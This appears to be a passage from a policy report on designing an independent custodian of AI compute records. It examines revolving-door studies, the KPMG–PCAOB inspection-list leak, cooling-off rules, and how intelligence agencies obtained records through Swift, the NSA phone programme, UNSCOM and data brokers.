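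The prospect of a bank job also seems to have made analysts work harder. Kempf estimated this effect from swings in banks' hiring and from departures of analysts who started in the same year but rated other products. When an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%. Yet analysts who were optimistic about a bank's deal were more likely to get a job there. According to ProMarket, Kempf also found that analysts rated their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year at Moody's.

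Lucca and colleagues studied banking more broadly, using the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for US bank regulators. They found that more officials left for the private sector around periods of severe enforcement, whereas fewer should leave at such times if officials trade leniency for jobs. This fits regulatory schooling better than an exchange of favours, but they call the evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent", since total departures can't be used to tell whether a particular official did a particular bank a favour.

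### Why the studies disagree

These studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. deHaan and colleagues asked whether lawyers who leave are more lenient on average, while Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether an examiner favours a particular firm. Both findings can be true in the same office. In Kempf's study, the hope of a job made analysts more accurate in general, but some still favoured the bank they wanted to join.

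The studies also differ in what researchers could observe. The patent records include both failed and successful applications. The SEC does not name companies that it investigated but never charged, so deHaan and colleagues could not see whether lawyers dropped cases against possible employers. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made a similar point to The New York Times, saying that POGO had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before a case reached the courts.

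Employers also want different things from the officials they hire. A patent firm benefits directly when an examiner grants its application. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how the agency builds a strong case, and an SEC lawyer can demonstrate that knowledge by building one. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that scholars' conclusions about the revolving door vary with the agency they study. Even for the SEC alone, Cox and Thomas, in *Revolving Elites* (2019), judged the research inconclusive on whether departures weaken enforcement.

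Checking the labels on compute jobs looks more like examining patents than like bringing lawsuits. One reviewer makes many small decisions, the developer may well know who made them, and each favourable decision helps the developer immediately. Supervision may also resemble that at the patent office, where Tabakovic and Wollmann describe managers approving junior examiners' work with little scrutiny because they are busy and rejections slow production. As an illustration, a reviewer who accepted a future employer's labels 8.5 percentage points more often than other developers' would accept 85 more of that employer's labels in every 1,000 disputed jobs. A custodian should probably worry more about such favouritism than about staff who are lax with everybody.

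### How KPMG got its overseer's inspection lists

Staff can also take records with them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audits of US public companies. It keeps its choice of audits confidential until it notifies the audit firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined, and KPMG badly wanted better results.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on the team inspecting the firm. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of David Britt, CPA* (2021), Sweet left with the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year and the criteria it used to choose them. He testified that a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from. KPMG then hired his former colleague Cynthia Holder, who had passed him more material while she was still at the PCAOB.

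In March 2016, according to the SEC, another PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, called Holder and read out the names of 13 clients due for inspection. KPMG had already issued its audit reports for them, but its rules allowed 45 days to assemble the final files. Staff used that time to review and revise the papers for seven banks. The inspectors then did not criticize how KPMG had audited general loan-loss allowances, a frequent problem in earlier years, and two of the audits looked so good that the PCAOB wanted to learn from them. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected the audits of ten other banks instead and found deficiencies in the auditing of these allowances at six.

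Wada passed on another list in early 2017. This time a KPMG partner who received a warning about her audit suspected where it came from. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) records that KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on training exams.

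The criminal cases failed after an appeals court ruled in another case that confidential regulatory information is not "property" under the wire fraud statute. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* notes that the government then conceded it had not proved the PCAOB's lists were property. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that a judge vacated Holder's convictions after she had served an eight-month sentence. A law that sets up a custodian should therefore make misuse of its records and inspection plans an offence in itself, so that prosecutors do not have to prove the information is property.

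At a compute custodian, the equivalent would be a leak of the list of jobs that reviewers intend to open. A developer that saw the list could tidy up the code and descriptions in advance. The custodian can prevent this by requiring the developer to lock its log before the custodian draws a random sample. The list would then not exist until the developer could no longer change anything, and a former employee who knew the selection method could not predict which jobs would be drawn. KPMG has since cut the time it allows for assembling electronic files to two business days.

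### Where AI officials go

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former federal chief AI officers and found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. That gives little support to the idea that a government AI job is mainly a route to a new career in industry. But the sample is small, and these officers manage how their own agencies use AI, so few could have done a developer the kind of favour a custodian's reviewer could.

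*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, had counted 98 former senior officials in the AI industry by 3 August. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), Dardari describes such hiring as one of the industry's tools for winning lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The tracker's researchers searched specifically for Biden officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards, and they counted consultancies and venture capital firms as part of the industry. The count does not give the share of officials who made such moves, and neither this group nor Brookings tested whether anyone had favoured a future employer while in office.

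### The door to the intelligence agencies

Few people outside intelligence agencies have experience of defending records against a hostile state, so a custodian that refuses to hire former intelligence officers might have weaker security. But if it hires many of them, it will depend on people who formed their friendships and habits at an organisation that wants to read the records, and who may work there again.

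The human capital hypothesis is less reassuring when the future employer is an intelligence agency. A developer might hire a strict reviewer to help it prepare for strict reviews. An intelligence agency might hire a custodian's analyst for the same knowledge of logs, but it has little use for skill at refusing its requests. It benefits directly from each request the custodian approves, as a patent firm benefits from each patent granted. By this reasoning, staff who hope to join an agency are more likely to be lenient than strict, but there is no data to test this.

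None of the studies above follows staff who move between an overseer and an intelligence agency, so their percentages don't cover such moves. Their methods would also be hard to apply here. Tabakovic and Wollmann could match a million decisions to named examiners because the patent office makes its records available, whereas a custodian would have to keep many of its releases to an agency secret. The custodian could still log who approved each release and where that person worked before and afterwards, and let an overseer with security clearance look for the same pattern.

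The public can see only individual careers, and these connect security agencies with developers. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll in November 2026, two months after he left his post as US Army secretary, according to *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026). Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires significant officials to strengthen its relationship and business with government. Neither hire is evidence of capture, but they suggest that a custodian's employee could please an agency and a developer at the same time, since a good reference from one may help with a job at the other.

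Intelligence officials also have a growing role in AI policy. In October the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took charge of a White House task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). If such a body helped design a custodian, it could influence which of the custodian's posts require a security clearance.

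A clearance is the government's permission for a person to see secret information. In the United States, a person needs a sponsor to apply for one, and the government decides whether to grant it. A rejected candidate has limited recourse. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of a decision to deny a clearance.

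Control over clearances would give an agency a veto over the custodian's staff. If ten qualified people apply for four cleared posts, and the agency turns down the three who have criticised its surveillance, the custodian must choose from the other seven. Improper requests may then go unchallenged, because the people most likely to refuse them were not hired. Slow clearances can have a similar effect, because a custodian that waits a year for its own staff to be cleared may borrow agency employees in the meantime and come to depend on them.

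The agency could also withdraw clearances from people already in post. In the earlier invented example, the penalty was 40. If losing its cleared staff would leave the custodian another 20 worse off, the chance of detection needed to protect the records would rise from 37.5% to 87.5%.

### What a cooling-off period can do

A cooling-off period is a time after leaving a post during which a person may not work for certain employers or may not do certain work for them. The second kind is weaker, because the person can still help the new employer in other ways. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former enforcement director, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for the firm's clients for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still advise the firm and its clients behind the scenes. This gap would be serious for a custodian,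 because a former reviewer could explain to a new employer how reviewers choose and test computing jobs without ever contacting former colleagues.

A ban on the job itself would do more. The table below applies a one-year ban to the KPMG case.

| What happened | Effect of a one-year ban |
|---|---|
| May 2015: Sweet starts at KPMG with that year's inspection list | He could not have started until April 2016, when the list was old |
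| March 2016: Wada reads 13 names to Holder | She could not have joined KPMG until August 2016 |
| Early 2017: Wada gives Holder the new lists | None, because the ban would have ended |

The ban would have blocked the first two routes, though Wada could have called someone else at KPMG. It would not have stopped Holder from sending material to Sweet while she still worked for the PCAOB.

Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the financial crisis, wanted regulators banned for life from working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. Lucca and his colleagues were not convinced that the revolving door itself caused ineffective regulation, and they warned in Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* that limits on movement could make recruitment and retention worse. In their data, about 88% of people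 who started work at a bank regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and the most educated tended to leave soonest.

Tabakovic and Wollmann give the same warning about patent examiners, despite the favouritism they found. A ban might deter talented people from joining, and those who did join might put in less effort. Kempf's estimates suggest that the loss of effort could be large. But these are predictions based on people who were free to move, not measurements of a ban's effects.

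Kempf expects a narrow ban, covering only companies that an analyst has recently rated, to do less harm than a broad one. With five developers, the difference between the two bans depends on how the custodian assigns reviewers. Under a narrow ban, a reviewer who has checked only two developers in the past year could still join any of the other three. But if the custodian rotates everyone through all five, to stop reviewers from growing too close to one company and adopting its outlook, even a narrow ban closes the whole industry to them. Assigning each reviewer a fixed pair of developers for a year or two at a time would be a reasonable compromise.

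The custodian could also pay departing staff while they wait. If 12 technical staff left each year and each received $300,000 for a year away from the industry, the cost would be $3.6 million, about 7% of the $50 million budget assumed earlier. That is expensive, but probably cheaper than matching developers' salaries for the entire staff. deHaan and colleagues mention higher pay as an alternative to a ban, and expect that an agency that imposed a ban would have to pay more anyway.

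For intelligence agencies, the cooling-off period should apply in both directions. Former officers should not approve requests from their old agency for several years after they arrive, and nobody should work at the custodian while an agency holds a job open for them. A ban on hiring former officers would deprive the custodian of too much expertise. It can instead let them run its defences without giving them permission to read or release the records.

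The case for a similar ban on new arrivals from developers is weaker. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers. A rule that new reviewers may not check their last employer's records would address the obvious conflict of interest.

### Recusal, mixed teams and clearances

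Recusal means stepping aside from decisions in which one has a personal interest. Holder recused herself from PCAOB matters involving KPMG while she sought a job there, according to *KPMG Partner, PCAOB Official Guilty Stealing Board Inspection Schedules*, but she still fetched Sweet's old notes for him and later sent other information. A custodian should therefore cut off an employee's access to a developer's files on the day the employee is recused from matters involving that developer.

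Employees may also keep job talks secret. A study of equity analysts, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, examined hundreds of reports by analysts who moved to companies they covered. None disclosed the conflict, although the rules required analysts to reveal that they were pursuing or had accepted a job with a company they wrote about. The custodian could also require developers and agencies to report any job discussions with its staff, and to pay a penalty if they don't.

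Some reviewers will still do favours for future employers, and the custodian can look for these afterwards. US law already requires credit-rating agencies to review the past work of analysts who leave for companies they rated. A custodian could do this easily because the logs remain on file. Whenever a reviewer left for a developer, a colleague could relabel a random sample of the jobs the reviewer had judged in their final year. The analysts Kempf studied became less accurate about their future employers in their own final year. Reviewers who knew about this check would have less reason to do favours.

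The custodian should pair reviewers who have different backgrounds and job prospects, so that an outside party finds it harder to win over both. If a developer could win over one reviewer in ten, it would win over both members of a randomly chosen pair only one time in a hundred. Two reviewers who both hope to join that developer do not give this protection. A former engineer may be slow to question a label that favours a developer but quick to object when an agency asks for names, and a former intelligence officer may do the opposite. Each sensitive decision should therefore need the agreement of someone with no ties to the party that benefits. A simple majority vote would be weaker, because the two groups could agree to approve a lenient label for a developer in exchange for a generous release of records to an agency.

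Working in teams gives little protection if one agency has approved every member. The custodian can limit that agency's power over staffing by requiring clearances only for the few people who handle secret requests or intelligence about attacks. Staff who check labels, draw samples or manage the budget can work without one. For posts that do require clearance, a government body with no use for compute records should decide by a deadline and give written reasons that an independent overseer can read. The custodian should also report how many clearances the government refused, delayed or withdrew, since a sudden rise after a dispute would be a warning sign.

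A small cleared unit is risky because colleagues outside it cannot see what it releases. The law should name a cleared recipient, outside both the custodian and the agency, to whom the unit's members can report improper access. Whistleblower protection should also cover people who work for developers and agencies, since the partner whose suspicions exposed the KPMG leak worked for the firm that was receiving the lists. An agency could punish whistleblowers by withdrawing their clearance without formally dismissing them, so the custodian should guarantee their salary and a post that needs no clearance until an outside review is complete.

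## How intelligence agencies gain access to records held by others

An intelligence agency can read a custodian's records without winning over anyone on the custodian's staff. It may use a legal order or buy a copy from another company. These methods differ in who learns of the access and who can refuse it, so a safeguard that blocks one may not block another.

An open legal order, such as an ordinary subpoena or search warrant, compels the holder to produce records and usually leaves it free to tell the people concerned. A secret order also compels the holder, but forbids it to tell anyone except its lawyers and the staff who carry out the order. An agency can also buy records from the holder or from a broker who has copies. A holder can also help voluntarily, by handing over records that no law requires it to give. In covert use, the agency works through the holder's staff or equipment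 without the management's knowledge.

| Route | Who is likely to notice | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Open legal order | The holder, the people affected and often the public | A court, if the holder or those people object |
| Secret order | A few of the holder's staff and a closed court | The closed court, before it issues the order or if the holder objects |
| Purchase | The buyer and the seller | The seller |
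| Voluntary help | Whoever the holder chooses to tell | The holder |
| Covert use | Perhaps nobody outside the agency | Nobody, until someone discovers it |

No compute custodians exist yet, so the evidence in this section comes mainly from a payments network, telephone companies and an arms inspectorate.

### Swift and the US Treasury

Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a bank-owned Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It handled 2.5 billion messages in 2005, according to the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006), the joint view of the EU's data protection authorities. The messages name the payer and the payee. Swift kept a copy of every message for 124 days at each of two centres, one in Europe and one in the United States, so a US subpoena to the American centre could reach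 a payment between two Europeans.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began sending Swift administrative subpoenas, which an official can issue without asking a judge. Privacy International's *Pulling a Swift one* reports that John Snow, the Treasury secretary when the story broke, said the first subpoenas were narrow, but that Swift could not search for individuals and offered all its records instead. Swift (2007) describes compulsory subpoenas for "limited sets of data", but the Working Party called their scope very wide. They covered any transaction that might relate to terrorism, in a list of countries, for periods of up to several weeks. Swift had complied with 64 of them by late 2006.

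If Snow's account is right, Swift transferred data in bulk because its software could not extract only what was requested. If a custodian's database could not pick out one user's entries for one week, the custodian would also have to choose between handing over far too much and handing over nothing.

Swift did negotiate over how the data would be used. Treasury analysts searched it in a "black box" that the US government owned. Each search had to concern someone with an identified link to terrorism, and the analysts could not look for tax evasion, money laundering or commercial secrets. Swift's auditors worked on site and reviewed every query, and an outside firm checked the arrangements.

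Some of these protections came late. Privacy International cites a Los Angeles Times report that, two years into the programme, Swift's executives were no longer happy to rely on oral assurances. According to the Center for Effective Government, shortly before the public learned of the programme, the Treasury agreed to let Swift's representatives sit alongside its officials and block searches.

Swift told its board and the central banks that oversaw it about the subpoenas, but not the thousands of institutions whose customers' names it was passing on. It argued that telling them would have broken its published policy of not commenting on subpoenas. So at least part of the secrecy was Swift's own choice. A holder that keeps quiet about an ordinary subpoena can make it nearly as hard to detect as a secret order.

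The central banks did not raise the alarm either. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, found that the central banks of the Group of Ten countries had known about the transfers since 2002. They decided that these fell outside their oversight, which focused on financial stability. The European Central Bank and many of the others also interpreted their duty of professional secrecy as barring them from telling privacy authorities. They did not use persuasion, their main power over Swift. An overseer whose only job was to check that compute records were accurate could easily decide that an agency's access to them was also outside its role.

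Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. *Bank Data Sifted in Secret by U.S. To Block Terror*, by Lichtblau and Risen in The New York Times, described how counterterrorism officials had gained access to the records. Five months later the Working Party concluded that Swift had broken EU data protection law and that its private controls "in no way replace" scrutiny by an independent authority. Belgium's privacy commission found a massive and long-term violation of European principles.

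Swift disputed both findings. In a reply of more than 60 pages, its main legal argument was that it only processed data on behalf of banks, and that the banks therefore bore most of the responsibility. It also said that nobody had produced any evidence of abuse, and the Belgian public prosecutor took no action. The controls may well have limited the analysts to terrorism cases. But the public did not know about the arrangement for nearly five years, and during that time the only assurance that the controls worked came from the Treasury and Swift.

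### The EU agreement and its auditors

On 1 January 2010 Swift split its network into a European zone and an American one. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) explains that the US programme then needed an agreement with the EU to continue as before. The European Parliament rejected the first version and approved a revised one in July 2010. By moving the records, Swift had given the Parliament a power to refuse that it lacked while the American centre held a full copy.

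Under the agreement, the Treasury sends each request for bulk data to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol must confirm that the request is as narrow as possible before Swift may release anything. The European Parliament's *SWIFT implementation report* (2011) says Isabel Cruz, who chaired Europol's data protection watchdog, told its members that the first four requests were almost identical and too abstract for Europol to verify. She said US officials had persuaded Europol's staff with information given orally, which left the watchdog nothing to check. Europol approved every request anyway, according to Statewatch's *EU-USA SWIFT DEAL* (2011).

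Europol also had a reason to approve the Treasury's requests generously, because it receives leads that the Treasury finds in the bulk data, though not the data itself. According to the Commission's review, Europol received almost half of all leads in the three years to November 2021. Sarah Ludford, a member of the European Parliament, compared the arrangement to putting a fox in charge of a chicken coop. A police or cyber-defence agency that approved access to compute records and then shared in the results would have the same conflict of interest.

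Europol's checks seem to have improved under repeated inspection. The EDPS (2019) examined the six latest requests, interviewed everyone at Europol who had handled them, and concluded that Europol "manages well" the verifications, as quoted in Statewatch's *European Data Protection Supervisor*. The Treasury was also providing fuller supporting documents, largely because Europol had asked for more. In one annual evaluation, the Treasury recommended dropping three countries or territories and two types of message that had yielded little, and adding three others.

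A separate group watches the searches themselves. Swift appoints three full-time overseers and the Commission appoints another, and all four work at the Treasury. They can see each search as it happens, demand the evidence behind it and block it. The Treasury does not pass on any results until the overseers have finished checking. Between December 2018 and November 2021 its analysts ran 29,807 searches. The overseers checked all of them within one working day, queried 697 and blocked 114 because the search terms were too broad.

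That is about 40 searches per working day, or ten per overseer, which is few enough to read properly. The overseers blocked about one search in 260. This rate could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient, but the overseers did use their power to block searches, which many such bodies have but do not use.

The Commission's reviewers found no breach in a random sample of 20 searches, but if 1% of all searches had been improper, a sample of that size would have had only an 18% chance of including any of them. Raising the chance to 95% would have taken about 300 searches. The reviewers also had to sign non-disclosure agreements, could not see some classified details, and had to let the Treasury read the report first to identify secrets. The total volume of data that Swift hands over remains secret because the Treasury says that terrorists could use it to work out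 which types of message to avoid. The Treasury may be right, but the secrecy leaves the public unable to judge how much data a "narrow" request covers.

### Who should hold America's telephone records

In 2014 the United States came close to creating an independent custodian for a very large set of phone records. Documents leaked in June 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all domestic telephone calls. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the records showed the numbers, date, time and duration of each call but not what anyone said. Phone companies supplied them under secret orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC).

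The companies could have challenged these orders, but a FISC judge noted in August 2013 that none ever had. One company did in January 2014, and the court rejected its petition within three months. The FISC's *BR 14-01 Opinion and Order* (2014) mentions that the company had kept complying in the meantime. A phone company has little reason to fight for customers who don't know that it is handing over their records, and a custodian would have no more reason unless its mandate required it to challenge such orders.

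In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended that the government stop holding the phone records and either leave them with the phone companies or give them to a private third party. The NSA would need a court's approval to see them. Cass Sunstein, a law professor in the group, told the New Republic that the change would not deprive the government of anything it deserved to have.

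The intelligence agencies then asked industry how it might work. Nextgov's *ODNI enlists telecoms to find metadata storage solution* (2014) reports a request for ideas, dated 5 February, on keeping the records available to spy agencies without storing them on government premises. The requirements listed in Dice (2014) include near real-time access, simultaneous searches across several companies' data, and a system that works 99.9% of the time. The holder would also have to prevent unauthorised searches.

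These requirements conflict. At 99.9% availability, the system could be down for less than nine hours a year. A holder that promised this and near real-time answers would have to automate nearly all its approvals, and would have little chance to read a request and question it. Dice also thought the agencies might in effect be asking large defence contractors for a design. Such a company could run the database securely, but its biggest customers would include the agencies whose requests it was supposed to control.

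President Obama had set out the main objections on 17 January. He said that a third party with a single database would be performing "essentially a government function", at greater expense, with more legal ambiguity and perhaps less accountability, and that this might do little for public confidence. He also doubted that relying on the phone companies alone would work well, since they might have to change their procedures in ways that raised new privacy concerns. The companies did not want to be required to keep records for longer than their business needed.

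The objection about accountability also applies to a compute custodian. A private body may fall outside the freedom-of-information laws and legislative hearings that apply to a government office, and courts may have to decide whether constitutional limits on the state apply to it. The objection about a single database is weaker here than it was for telephone records, because a compute custodian could compare records from several companies. The phone companies already had every record the NSA wanted, so a third party would have added only a new place to steal them from.

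In March 2014 the White House decided that phone companies should hold the records, for only as long as they already did. The government would need a court order to get them, except in an emergency. The agencies accepted this. emptywheel (2015) quotes Robert Litt, the top lawyer in the office of the director of national intelligence, as hoping for a law that would keep the "essential capabilities" of bulk collection without the bulk collection.

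Congress passed that law, the USA Freedom Act, on 2 June 2015. It allowed 180 more days of bulk collection. Because the programme was now public, outsiders could object to it in the FISC, which had once heard only from the government and the phone companies. *Motion in Opposition to Government's Imminent or Recently-Made Request* (Cuccinelli, 2015) asked the court not to let collection resume, but the court allowed collection until the 180 days were up. After that, the NSA had to ask the companies for records connected to a specific person, account or device.

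The NSA still received large numbers of call records after the law left them with the phone companies. The law let the agency collect records of a target's contacts and of those people's contacts. By the government's count, the NSA received about 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted everything it had collected this way since 2015, because some companies had sent records that it had no authority to receive. It stopped using the system early in 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

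Requests for compute records could spread in the same way. An order that began with one suspicious user might extend to every job that used the same dataset, and then to every user who ran one of those jobs. A mandate should state how many such steps an order may cover and cap the number of entries the custodian may release under that order without going back to the court.

### UNSCOM in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid documents and equipment from it. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts, equipment and information from governments. Some of these governments wanted to know about Saddam Hussein's movements for their own reasons.

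UNSCOM knew about one eavesdropping operation because it had started the operation itself. According to Time, Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply scanners that could pick up the radio and mobile phone traffic of Iraqi security units. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks. The eavesdropping served UNSCOM's mandate, since UNSCOM was trying to learn how Iraq concealed its weapons. Ritter told The Boston Globe, in an article archived by the Global Policy Forum, that his team discarded anything it heard about Hussein's personal safety.

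Ritter said that this changed in March 1998, when the United States pressed Britain and Israel to stop supporting the operation and took it over with the approval of UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler. Ritter had resigned in protest before the interview and was hardly neutral. But the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded transmissions, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

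On 2 March 1999 The Washington Post reported that the United States had also used UNSCOM as cover for eavesdropping without UNSCOM's knowledge. Arms Control Today stresses that this operation was meant to gather information unrelated to Iraq's banned weapons. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly. Butler, the former chairman Rolf Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing of it, and Butler had rejected earlier reports that UNSCOM had helped to undermine Hussein (Global Policy Forum). Unlike the first operation, which is well documented, this one rests on press reports that no government confirmed.

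The two would have required different defences. In the first, Butler could have refused the American offer, at the risk of losing the intercepts. In the second, UNSCOM had no offer to refuse, so it could have protected itself only by inspecting its own equipment and staff. Governments had lent it many of those staff and continued to pay them.

Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. In *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, Crossette (1999) writes that diplomats said the inspection system was now less likely to survive, and that some officials also feared for other UN disarmament work.

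However, the spying reports did not stop the inspections, because the inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes and about three weeks before the first big newspaper stories. Iraq did not let them back. *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic, 1999) connects UNSCOM's apparent demise with Iraq's refusal to meet its obligations and a widening split in the Security Council. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Butler blamed Russia, China and France, and accused them of spreading a falsehood about nerve agent samples in UNSCOM's Baghdad laboratory to get rid of the commission. The spying reports most likely destroyed whatever chance UNSCOM had of going back.

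In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, its weapons inspection body for Iraq, with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give the inspectors intelligence but receive none in return. A compute custodian could adopt the same rule for tips about hidden data centres. An agency could still influence which companies the custodian investigates by choosing which ones to give tips about, so the custodian should record each tip and the number received about each developer.

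### Buying the data instead

An agency that can buy records needs neither a legal order nor the holder's goodwill. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain an extended record of a person's past phone locations from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it did not read the ruling as covering location data bought from brokers. It had bought such data, and said that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the American part of it. In a letter that Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it bought records of internet traffic, without the content, including some about purely domestic communications.

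A panel of advisers to the director of national intelligence reported in January 2022 that commercially available data was valuable for intelligence but now included sensitive facts about nearly everyone, of a kind agencies could once get only through targeted collection. The director's office released the report in June 2023.

US law leaves a gap because it regulates only particular sellers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids phone and internet companies from giving the government customer records without legal process. But it lets them share records other than the content of messages with private parties, who may then sell those records to the government. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have closed this gap. The Senate did not pass the bill, and it had not become law by the end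 of 2025. In May 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a policy that requires intelligence agencies to assess and protect sensitive data they buy. The agencies wrote this policy themselves and can change it without a vote in Congress.

Of the lawful ways an agency can get records, buying them is the hardest for outsiders to notice, because neither the agency nor the seller has to tell a court or the people the records describe. Only the seller can refuse, and it has a financial reason to agree.

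A custodian's mandate can forbid it to sell records, but other companies hold fragments of the same information. A cloud reseller knows what its customers rented, a firm that sells monitoring software for data centres may know how busy each rack is, and a payments processor knows who paid. An agency that bought three or four such sets of records might reconstruct the chip-hours in a developer's log fairly well, though not the names of its models or datasets. The ban on selling would also have to bind every contractor that handles the custodian's data. A custodian that is short of money might be tempted to sell "anonymised" market reports, but if these covered only five developers, a reader could easily recognise each one.

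### What suspicion did to Nvidia in China

Even an unproven accusation can do damage. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a chip the company had designed to meet US limits on exports to China. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents.

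Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that they contained no kill switches or spyware either, and argued that building such features would invite attacks by hackers. The regulator published no technical evidence. Within weeks, news organisations reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, and that Nvidia had asked some suppliers to stop work on it.

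The regulator may have been motivated by trade rather than suspicion. China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and the United States had only just agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 after banning them in April. A security complaint was useful in that trade dispute. A government that wanted to leave an agreement about compute could similarly accuse an international custodian of helping a foreign agency. The custodian could not prove that it had never done so, just as Nvidia could not prove that its chips contained no backdoor.

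The custodian would also be more vulnerable than Nvidia to a loss of trust. A chip keeps working after its buyer stops trusting the maker, and Nvidia had customers elsewhere. An international custodian would have no records to compare once a major government told its companies to stop sending them, and that government could cite UNSCOM as a precedent. The custodian's best protection is to let each member inspect its systems, including the hardware, at short notice, because a government that doubts the custodian will give little weight to its assurances.

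### The agencies' case for access

Intelligence agencies have serious reasons to want compute records. A foreign service that stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would need many chips to run the model at scale, and might rent them through front companies in several countries. Each cloud provider would see one ordinary customer, but a custodian of their records could see that five customers with the same payment source had started the same kind of job in the same week. An agency might also have information the custodian lacks, such as the name behind a front company, and be unable to share it without exposing an informant.

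The Swift programme provides some evidence that such access can be useful. During the three years covered by the Commission's 2022 review, European governments and Europol asked the Treasury for 508 searches, compared with 15 in the agreement's first six months. The replies contained 47,845 leads. The Commission says that the data contributed to the investigation of a terrorist attack in Vienna, and Europol uses the programme in every terrorist incident it is involved in. But heavy use doesn't prove that the programme gets results. About two-fifths of the requests (202) found nothing, although that can itself help an investigator, and the Treasury complained that it often never heard whether its leads had been useful.

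The telephone programme's documented results fell far short of the claims made for it. The Heritage Foundation's *Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act and Metadata Collection* credited American success in foiling attacks largely to intelligence capabilities that included these records. In 2014, the US government's independent privacy oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board later reported that the narrower system that followed cost about $100 million over four years and produced only two intelligence reports with information the FBI did not already have.

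Both programmes had secret successes that outsiders cannot fully assess, though the board's members could assess them better than most because they had access to classified material. It would be sensible to give agencies access to compute records for a few named purposes, such as investigating the theft of weights, and to make each renewal depend on what they had found. An agency would have to tell an overseer with security clearance how many of the entries it received had helped in a case. This would also give the agency a reason to request fewer entries, since thousands of useless ones would lower the share that had helped.

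### Usage figures and encrypted content

What US agencies could compel a custodian to hand over would depend on what it held. Lu distinguishes usage figures from encrypted content and traces the weak protection of usage figures to *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In that case, the Supreme Court held that callers could not expect privacy in the numbers they dialled, because they gave those numbers to a phone company that recorded them for its own business. Lower courts have said the same of internet addresses and of the "to" and "from" lines of emails. Chip-hours and bills are business records much like these.

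For content, Lu relies on later cases, such as *Carpenter* and a 2014 ruling on searching mobile phones, in which the Court treated digital records differently because they are so extensive and revealing. Lu also compares encrypting a file to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had argued the opposite in 2001, comparing encryption to writing in code or a foreign language, which has never stopped the police from reading a document they hold lawfully. Lu cites other scholars, who reply that an investigator can translate a language but cannot guess a modern key. Lu's argument seems stronger for cloud computing, but courts had not ruled on it when Lu wrote in 2025.

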